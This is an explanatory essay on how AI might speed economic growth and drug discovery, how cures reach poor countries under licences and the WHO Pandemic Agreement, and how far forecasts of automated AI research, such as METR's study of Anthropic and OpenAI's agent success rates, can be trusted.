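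Publishing the attack would probably have been worse, because criminals and spies would have had it before most systems were safe. Responsible sharing would have meant confidentially telling cyber agencies in more countries which algorithms to replace, and lending engineers to those with few of their own. Even naming the algorithms carries some risk, since a government that knows where to look might find the attack and use it to read its rivals' messages. Helping with the repairs would be benefit sharing, unlike handing over the attack, which would be power sharing.

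Anthropic has published attacks that posed less danger. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and noted that the findings affected no system in use.

The US government may soon make that choice. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant AI code-breaking result. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at its request. Under the rule, the government could decide which countries hear about a flaw and when, but only for American discoveries. Two companies found these weaknesses separately, so a laboratory in another country may well find them too.

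### How automated research could speed up growth

In a 2019 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked what would happen if machines took over the production of ideas as well as goods. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build on that work. With the values they choose, their equation for research is:

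new ideas per year = q × R / Q²

Here Q is the stock of existing ideas, R is the amount of research, and q is a constant. Dividing both sides by Q gives the growth rate of ideas, q × R / Q³. Ideas therefore get harder to find as the stock grows. Each time it doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes eight times as much research.

The number of human researchers can't keep multiplying, but the number of machines doing research might. More machines would produce more ideas, the ideas would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more machines. If each doubling of ideas raised output, and with it the research budget, more than eightfold, growth would keep accelerating. Aghion and his co-authors found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In the equations, income can even become infinite by a certain date, though a real economy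 would hit physical limits first.

### The slowest step

An explosion like this requires automating nearly everything. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Even when a computer can do one step almost instantly, the steps it can't do still limit how fast the work gets done.

AI's effect on research varies by field. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that it depends on how many of a field's research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. In a hypothetical example, four projects would each take ten years today. AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, but experiments and construction take as long as before. The split between thinking and other work is invented.

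| Project | Thinking today | Experiments and construction | Total with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer-checked proof** | 10 years | None | 5 weeks | 100 times |
| **Software** | 9.5 years | 6 months | 7 months | 17 times |
| **New battery** | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years and 18 days | 2 times |
| **New crop variety** | 2 years | 8 years | 8 years and 1 week | 1.25 times |

Making the thinking a million times faster would save the battery project only another 18 days. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) draws the same contrast between software, which AI can test thousands of times without physical experiments, and drugs or chips, which need them.

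The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because better thinking can reduce the number of experiments. Simulations could replace some tests, and robots could run others at night. If AI halved the time needed for the battery's experiments and construction to two and a half years, the project would finish about four times faster than today. But if AI proposes 100 times as many promising batteries, they will all have to wait for testing in the same laboratories.

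Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy's costs. Output then grows by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

σ measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one kind of task with more of another. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. The paper assumes that work that can be done on a computer makes up a third of the economy. Automating all of it would raise output by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, the paper's preferred value. With σ at 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and with σ at 0.75 output would more than triple. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists have to estimate from an economy without such AI.

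That calculation leaves out the new ideas that AI would produce, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate those. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040.

The historical data behind these simulations is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated each year. Its estimates imply that machines' productivity has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume,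 and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The weak-link argument seems right about the next few years for anything that has to be grown or built. It applies less to the long run, when AI may be able to automate the weak links.

Weak links also affect harms differently from benefits. A new battery reaches customers only when every step works, while an attacker needs to break only one link. Charles Jones therefore warns that weak links may delay the gains from AI but bring some of the risks sooner. The encryption flaws fit this pattern because finding them mostly took thinking, but replacing the encryption will take years of engineering.

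### Who chooses the questions

An idea can be free to everyone and still mainly help the people it was meant for. Maize breeders in the United States have worked hard on resistance to the western corn rootworm, a major pest there, but that resistance doesn't stop the stalk borer, which does more damage in much of Africa. *Inappropriate Technology*, by the economists Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry, estimates that such mismatches explain 15–20% of the differences in farm productivity between countries.

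Automated research could repeat this pattern on a larger scale. Companies will tend to use their systems on questions that bring profit or prestige. The scheduling rule saved Google money, and the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. These choices were not unreasonable, but people with other needs, such as cassava farmers, had no say in them.

One remedy would be to reserve some machine research time for questions that poorer countries choose. Astronomy already has a similar arrangement. Many of the world's best telescopes are in Chile but belong to foreign organisations, and Chilean astronomers generally get 10% of the observing time. Chile could ask for this because it has the dry, clear skies that telescopes need. Most countries have less to bargain with, although some have fields, disease samples or mineral deposits that researchers will want to study.

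An AI developer could promise other countries, for example, 1% of the computing power it uses for its own automated research. A percentage would grow with the company's research, while a fixed number of computing hours might soon be trivial. The promise should cover the company's best research system, because otherwise the company could meet the quota with an obsolete one. Scientists and officials from recipient countries would choose the questions, such as how to protect cassava from a virus or how to remove arsenic cheaply from well water. The developer would run the work on its own machines and reject proposals that could help someone make a weapon. Anyone could use the published results, and the developer would not have to hand over its system.

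At October 2026 list prices, enough AI for 1,000 typical OpenAI researchers would cost about $600 million a year. That is about 15% of the roughly $4 billion that governments, charities and companies together spend each year on research into neglected diseases, which mainly affect poor people and offer drug companies little profit. The developer would spend less than $600 million to provide the AI, but would have to turn away some paying customers when chips were scarce.

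### Are these problems short of thinking?

A plant breeder might object that cassava research lacks trial plots, trained staff and data on local soils and viruses, rather than ideas. Even a brilliant automated researcher has little to work with if nobody has sequenced the local strain of a virus. Cassava also takes about a year to grow, and a breeder has to test a new variety over several seasons and in several places. In the table, AI saves the crop project only two years out of ten.

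AlphaFold, an earlier DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, supports both sides. In 2022 DeepMind and its partners released predictions for more than 200 million proteins for free. Researchers who study neglected parasites got structures that their own laboratories might have needed years to work out. But DeepMind had trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over roughly five decades and put in a public archive. More computing power could not have replaced those measurements.

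So the objection is strong for new crop varieties and for most drugs, which need trials in people. It is weaker where data exist but few people have had time to analyse them, as with satellite images of small farms or the genomes of crop diseases, and weaker still for software and engineering design. AI can also make field trials more useful by choosing which 20 of 1,000 candidate plants to test.

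A quota of machine time alone could leave recipients with good proposals and no money to test them. One remedy would be to let them exchange some of that time, at a price agreed in advance, for cash to spend on trial plots or gene sequencing. Developers might resist, since lending spare computing power costs them less than its list price. But the recipients' choices would also help to test the objection, because if they kept swapping machine time for field trials, their research probably lacked something other than thinking.

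## If AI finds cures, what must happen before patients everywhere receive them?

Developing a drug, like breeding cassava, is slow because somebody has to try the new product on living things and wait for the results. Even so, the leaders of AI companies have made some of their boldest promises about medicine.

### The promise of a compressed century

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years (quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*). This "compressed 21st century", as he calls it, would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases and eliminating most cancers.

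The 5 to 10 years start when "powerful AI" arrives, by which Amodei means systems that are more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that such AI could be one to two years away or considerably further off, so the prediction has no fixed end date.

Amodei argues that much progress in biology comes from a few broadly useful methods, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR gene editing. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists first noticed CRISPR sequences in bacteria in 1987, but nobody turned them into a gene-editing tool until 2012. Millions of skilled AIs doing research might find many more such methods, and sooner.

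Dario Amodei accepts that the time needed for experiments and trials in patients limits the pace of medical progress. In remarks quoted in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, he is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one. He is more cautious about delivering cures than about discovering them, and thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

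Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, went further in April 2025. Asked whether AI could end all disease, he said this was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so" (Business Today, 2025). His argument builds on AlphaFold. If researchers know a protein's shape and function, they can work out what goes wrong in a disease and design a molecule that binds to the right spot. Techzim's *The Boldest Claim Yet* (2025) reports his view that developing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks.

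In January 2025 Hassabis hoped that Isomorphic's first drugs would enter clinical trials by the end of that year, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reports that Hassabis now expects a golden era of discovery after a turbulent 10 to 15 years. He did not withdraw his earlier claim, but it is hard to reconcile with this forecast.

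### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to drive a disease. Researchers look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. They then test it in people in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2, with perhaps a few hundred patients, checks for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the evidence.

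The table's success rates for each phase cover 2011 to 2020 and come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, published by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group. Its estimate of the time before trials comes from *How to improve R&D productivity*, a 2010 paper by Steven Paul and colleagues.

| Stage | Average time | Share that pass | Drugs left out of 100 |
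|---|---|---|---|
| **Discovery and animal tests** | 5.5 years | Not counted | 100 enter phase 1 |
| **Phase 1** | 2.3 years | 52% | 52 |
| **Phase 2** | 3.6 years | 28.9% | 15 |
| **Phase 3** | 3.3 years | 57.8% | 8.7 |
| **Regulator's review** | 1.3 years | 90.6% | 7.9 |

Developing a drug takes 16 years from start to finish, and about 92% of drugs that enter trials fail. A drug is most likely to fail in phase 2, often because its target turns out not to matter much in people.

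The next table shows what could change if AI cuts the time before trials to 2.5 years, which is roughly what the company Insilico Medicine reports for its lung drug rentosertib.

| Case | Years from target to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 16 | 7.9 |
| **Faster discovery** | 13 | 7.9 |
| **Phase 2 success doubles** | 16 | 15.7 |
| **Both** | 13 | 15.7 |
| **Both, and trials take half as long** | 8.4 | 15.7 |

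Faster discovery brings each successful drug to patients three years earlier and lets companies start more projects. But most drugs still fail in trials, and if the new ones fail as often as the old ones, companies will need more money and more volunteers to test them.

Doubling phase 2 success would produce twice as many medicines from the same number of early trials. This is ambitious but has some precedent. In a 2024 paper, *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics supported the link between target and disease. AI that is better at finding such links could raise the success rate.

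Even in the table's most optimistic case, a project started the day powerful AI arrived would take more than eight years. A single round of drugs would therefore use up most of Amodei's 5 to 10 years, leaving no time to learn from the results and try again.

Amodei has a reply, which is that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. Statistics support him. To detect a drug's effect reliably, a simple trial needs about this many patients in each group:

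patients per group = 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here δ is the average difference the drug makes and σ measures how much patients vary. The trial needs 400 patients per group if the difference is a fifth of σ, but only 25 if it is four-fifths of σ. A trial of a drug that works four times as well therefore needs a sixteenth as many patients.

Safety testing is harder to speed up. To be 95% confident that a side effect affects fewer than one person in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case. Some side effects also take years to appear, and better analysis before the trial can reduce the risk of these but can't rule it out.

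Covid-19 vaccines show how fast the process can go. In January 2020, Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Testing and approval took another 11 months. The phase 3 trial had about 30,000 participants, and 185 people in the placebo group fell ill with Covid, compared with 11 in the vaccine group. Companies overlapped trial phases, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

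The virus was also spreading so widely that the trial gave a result within months. Even a very effective drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease in healthy 60-year-olds would need a much longer trial, unless regulators accepted an early sign, such as a blood test result, in place of the disease itself.

### What AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues collected the early results in a 2024 paper, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* In phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs (about 88%) succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, close to the historical average.

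With so few drugs, the true phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The phase 1 result is firmer and suggests that AI helps design molecules that people can safely take. If that advantage holds and later phases succeed at their usual rates, about 13 of every 100 drugs would reach approval instead of 8, which would be very welcome but far from a compressed century.

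Rentosertib is a good test of AI's wider abilities, because Insilico used AI both to choose the target and design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. In a phase 2a trial reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Zuojun Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug.

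The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, although some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained 98 millilitres on average, while the 17 on the placebo lost 20.

This is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was short. Pamrevlumab, another drug for the same disease, looked good in a 48-week phase 2 trial with 103 patients but failed in a phase 3 trial with 356. Rentosertib needs a trial of at least that size before anyone can say it works.

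Verge Genomics was less successful when it used machine learning on tissue from patients to find a target for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. In December 2024 it stopped developing the resulting drug, VRG50635, for ALS after an early trial in patients found no sign that it helped. Most attempts to treat ALS fail, so this failure is weak evidence against AI, but it does show that a promising target picked by an AI system from human data can still be wrong.

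The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought in a deal worth at least $4 billion. In a phase 3 trial led by Linda Stein Gold, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of patients on an existing pill, deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 2026). The FDA has given zasocitinib a priority review based on phase 3 data from nearly 3,000 people (HCPLive, *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*, 2026). Its decision is due in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

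People dispute whether AI discovered zasocitinib. Its inventor, Nimbus Therapeutics, used Schrödinger's software, which relies heavily on physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, with machine learning in a supporting role. The drug's target was already known, since deucravacitinib acts on the same enzyme and has been on sale in the United States since 2022. Computers helped people find a better molecule for that target, which is valuable but easier than finding a new target.

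If physics-based design counts as AI, South Korea approved the first AI-designed medicine in June 2022. It was SKYCovione, a Covid vaccine built on protein particles that University of Washington researchers had designed on a computer. Under a narrower definition, which requires modern machine learning to have found the target or designed the molecule, no regulator appears to have approved an AI-discovered drug by early December 2026. Baricitinib comes close, because the company BenevolentAI used its software in early 2020 to identify this existing arthritis drug as a possible Covid treatment, and the FDA approved that use in 2022.

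### How long existing medicines took to reach poor countries

Before a drug approved by the FDA can reach a patient in Malawi, someone must make enough of it, someone must pay for it, Malawi's own regulator must allow it, and a clinic must have staff to give it. Each of these steps takes money and people, even if the formula is free to copy.

HIV treatment is the best-known example of delay. By 1996 doctors knew that a combination of three drugs could keep people with HIV alive, but it cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. Cipla could make it because India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves.

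Even at $350, most African patients and governments couldn't pay. At the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment, roughly 2% of those who needed it. Treatment spread after donors put in billions of dollars, mainly through the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the American programme PEPFAR. By 2024 more than 30 million people worldwide were taking HIV drugs.

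Political decisions can also cause deaths by delaying treatment. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government held back treatment even when a manufacturer offered one drug for free. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that these delays caused more than 330,000 deaths.

Newer HIV drugs have spread faster. The table compares three medicines by when they became available in rich countries and when cheap generics followed.

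| Medicine | Available in rich countries | Generics for poorer countries | Early US price per year | Generic price per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three-drug HIV treatment** | 1996 | 2001 | $10,000–15,000 | $350 at first, under $45 by 2023 |
| **Dolutegravir (HIV treatment)** | 2013 | 2017 | About $14,000 | $75, including two other drugs |
| **Lenacapavir (HIV prevention)** | June 2025 | November 2026 | $28,218 | $40 |

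Lenacapavir is an injection that people take twice a year to avoid catching HIV. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received it became infected. In October 2024, eight months before the FDA approved it for prevention, its American maker Gilead gave six companies royalty-free licences to sell generic versions in 120 countries. *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the first generic was approved 16 months after the original. The head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative said the wait is usually a decade.

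The licences were not enough by themselves. The Indian manufacturer Dr. Reddy's also got money, technical help and regulatory help from the Clinton initiative, a South African research institute and Unitaid, a global health agency, according to Cullinan. The Global Fund is also buying the generic lenacapavir. The world's first deliveries reached Zambia in November 2026, and Zimbabwe should get a shipment in early 2027, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026).

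The supply of lenacapavir is still small. More than 125,000 people in Africa have started taking it, while about 1.3 million people worldwide catch HIV each year. Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) reports that demand has far exceeded Gilead's own supply. Even the $40 price depends on donors, because a low-income country spends roughly that much on all of one person's health care in a year.

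The licences also leave out some countries that helped to test the drug. Gilead ran one of its large trials partly in Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, but the generic makers can't sell there. Drug companies often leave middle-income countries out of such licences because they hope to charge more than $40 there, but poorer people in those countries can't afford the higher price.

The distribution of Covid vaccines went wrong in another way. Britain authorised the first vaccine on 2 December 2020, and COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, made its first delivery to Ghana less than three months later. But rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply, and in March 2021 India restricted exports from the factory that COVAX depended on. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with about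 8% in low-income countries.

Poorer buyers did not always pay less. In early 2021, South Africa agreed to pay $5.25 a dose for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, while the European Union paid about $2.16. South African officials were told that Europe had earned a discount by investing in the vaccine's development.

Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that if COVAX had met its target of vaccinating 20% of each country's population, vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries in the first year of vaccination. But doses alone would not have achieved this. The Democratic Republic of the Congo received 1.7 million doses in March 2021 and gave back 1.3 million because it could not use them before they expired. It had delayed its campaign over safety worries, and many people did not want the vaccine.

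Whether patients receive a cure also depends on what form it takes. In 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease that costs $2.2 million in the United States. Doctors have to remove a patient's stem cells, send them to a factory for editing, destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy and then return the edited cells. Most babies with sickle cell disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa, where very few hospitals can do this.

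An AI system that could find several cures for the same disease might help more patients get treated if its users asked for one that is easy to deliver. A pill that survives heat would reach far more African patients than a cell therapy with slightly better results. Companies that sell mainly to American hospitals have little reason to look for such a pill, so a sharing scheme could pay them to look for it, or give recipient countries a say in which cure goes into trials.

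### What the WHO Pandemic Agreement would do

Gilead granted its licences voluntarily. After Covid, governments tried to agree on obligations to share before the next emergency, and World Health Organization members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025.

Its main sharing rule applies to manufacturers that take part in a system for sharing pathogens and benefits (text in World and Japan Database, 2025). In a pandemic emergency, each of these manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the pathogen as it makes them. It would have to donate at least 10% of its output and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute them according to risk and need.

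This could have made a large difference in 2021. Manufacturers produced about 11 billion Covid vaccine doses that year, so a fifth would have been 2.2 billion if all of them had taken part. COVAX delivered just under 1 billion.

None of this is in force. Under the resolution adopting the agreement (WHO, 2025), countries can sign only after they adopt an annex that sets out how the pathogen system works. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex for the WHO's annual assembly in May 2026, but they missed that date and now aim for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

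The dispute is over what countries get in return for sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts, but the European Union opposes them as too "transactional" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). African countries propose that each country or region keep control of its own pathogen data. A manufacturer would get access only after it accepted the data terms and signed a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, says no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

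James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, thinks pathogen samples give countries weak leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), he points out that a manufacturer can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, and it is hard to prove which sample or sequence a company used. He would instead attach the obligations to the authorisation and sale of the finished product, since a company can't avoid those steps.

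AI strengthens Love's argument. Moderna needed only a published sequence to design its vaccine, and a future AI system might design one that protects against a whole family of viruses without using any particular country's sample. Cullinan reports Pakistan's reply that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. Pakistan has a fair point about trust between countries, since a government that expects nothing in return may be slow to report an outbreak. But a company still would not have to pay for data it never needed.

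The agreement could therefore help a great deal with an AI-made vaccine against a new pandemic virus, if the annex passes and the manufacturer takes part. According to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*, the agreement will not bind the United States, where many of the leading AI and drug companies are based. An American manufacturer might still choose to sign a contract with the WHO.

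The 20% rule would not apply to most other cures, because a pandemic emergency has to involve a communicable disease that is spreading widely and threatening to overwhelm health systems. Cancer, lung fibrosis and ALS don't qualify. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, but it is a long-standing disease, and the definition requires an extraordinary event.

Other parts of the agreement would help only a little more. Governments would have to develop policies on access terms for publicly funded research, such as licences for manufacturers in developing countries, but these terms cover only pandemic-related products. The agreement also promotes the transfer of manufacturing know-how, but only "as mutually agreed", so a company could refuse.

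The lenacapavir licences are a better model for an AI-made malaria drug. A developer could license it to several generic manufacturers during phase 3 trials, and donors could pay those manufacturers to prepare. The developer would give up little income, since most people with malaria could never pay American prices. It might be much less willing to license a cancer drug this way, because middle-income countries such as Brazil would buy it at a high price.

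## When might these capabilities arrive, and how far can forecasts be trusted?

Anyone who wants factories ready to make an AI-designed malaria drug has to guess when AI will design one. "Advanced AI" covers several capabilities that could arrive far apart, so a single date for it doesn't help much. For example, AI might automate most AI research in 2028, do most office work by 2031 and still struggle to repair a water pump in 2036. A drug that AI designs in 2028 might not reach patients until the late 2030s.

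| Capability | What affects its date | What must follow before people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated AI research** | The work is digital, and developers own the chips and can test many results quickly | Developers turn the research into better products and sell or share them |
| **General remote work** | AI has to handle long, vague assignments that are hard to grade | Prices fall, and employers reorganise work and keep digital records |
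| **Physical work** | Robots need dexterity, and factories have to build each one | Buyers pay for robots, charge them and repair them |
| **Approved cures** | Trials take years even if AI finds the drug in a day | Manufacturers, donors and clinics get the drug to patients |

Automated AI research could bring the other dates forward by different amounts. It could quickly produce better AI remote workers, since they are software. It might design a better robot hand just as quickly, but factories would still have to make millions of copies.

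Price adds another delay. Suppose the first AI system that can do a bookkeeper's whole job costs 16 times what a bookkeeper in Zambia earns. If the price halves every year, the system won't be worth renting there until four years after the capability arrives.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Automated AI research has the best data of the four. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' capabilities, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks.

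The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

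METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on a similar index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps only because the company was catching up on the same kind of training. Epoch AI also dates a general acceleration to the arrival of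 reasoning models, although one of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should now continue at its new speed. If AI is driving that progress, it should keep getting faster as the models improve. Another year of data would help distinguish between these explanations.

Outsiders can't determine how close automated AI research is today because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Even people who have seen the evidence disagree. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. A foreign government trying to make the same judgment would know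 much less than Anthropic or METR.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish the job

OpenAI more directly measures how often its agents complete the research tasks its staff give them. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, The Rundown AI reports.

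The mix of tasks also changed, which makes the trend hard to interpret. For example, if an agent completes 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 26% to 72% would lift its success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agent. Such a large shift is unlikely, and OpenAI noted in September that its researchers were delegating more ambitious work over time. But part of the rise could come from people learning which tasks to delegate.

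The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of coding tasks for inference (running finished models). People also still make the important choices. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning was a tiny share of what agents produced, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

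Faster work on some tasks doesn't speed up the whole project equally. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from earlier in 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 1.6 times. If engineering took half of a project's time and nothing else got faster, the project would finish only 1.23 times as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 1.6) = 1.23

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings used in the estimate.

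The forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that near-full automation was plausible by the end of 2027. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August would reach 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two points would be above 90% by February 2027 but might then take a long time to cover the rest, and the last few per cent may include the decisions on which everything else depends.

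### Good experiments and good questions

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can choose good experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to decide what to try next. An attempt ends after it has used an H100, a powerful AI chip, for 40 hours, or after 120 hours in total.

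The researchers recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem. If an expert needed 20 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model would be twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's true advantage could be small or very large.

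This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Meanwhile, the models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends are possible if scores rise quickly at first and then level off. An expert may use the last ten chip-hours to gain a single point, so a slightly better model can match the expert's score in far less time.

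TasteVal gives the model its problem, but a real researcher also has to find one worth solving. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but did much worse on its concrete approaches. This test is a little unfair to AI, since an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly.

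*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A sharing scheme that lets recipient countries choose the questions would therefore leave people the part of research that AI still does worst.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

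Before a developer teaches a model to follow instructions, it trains the model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability given to the right token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and has risen by about 17% a year since.

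This looks like a sign that AI is speeding up AI research, but gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, gw points out, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a lot of spare computing power at once. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up this backlog.

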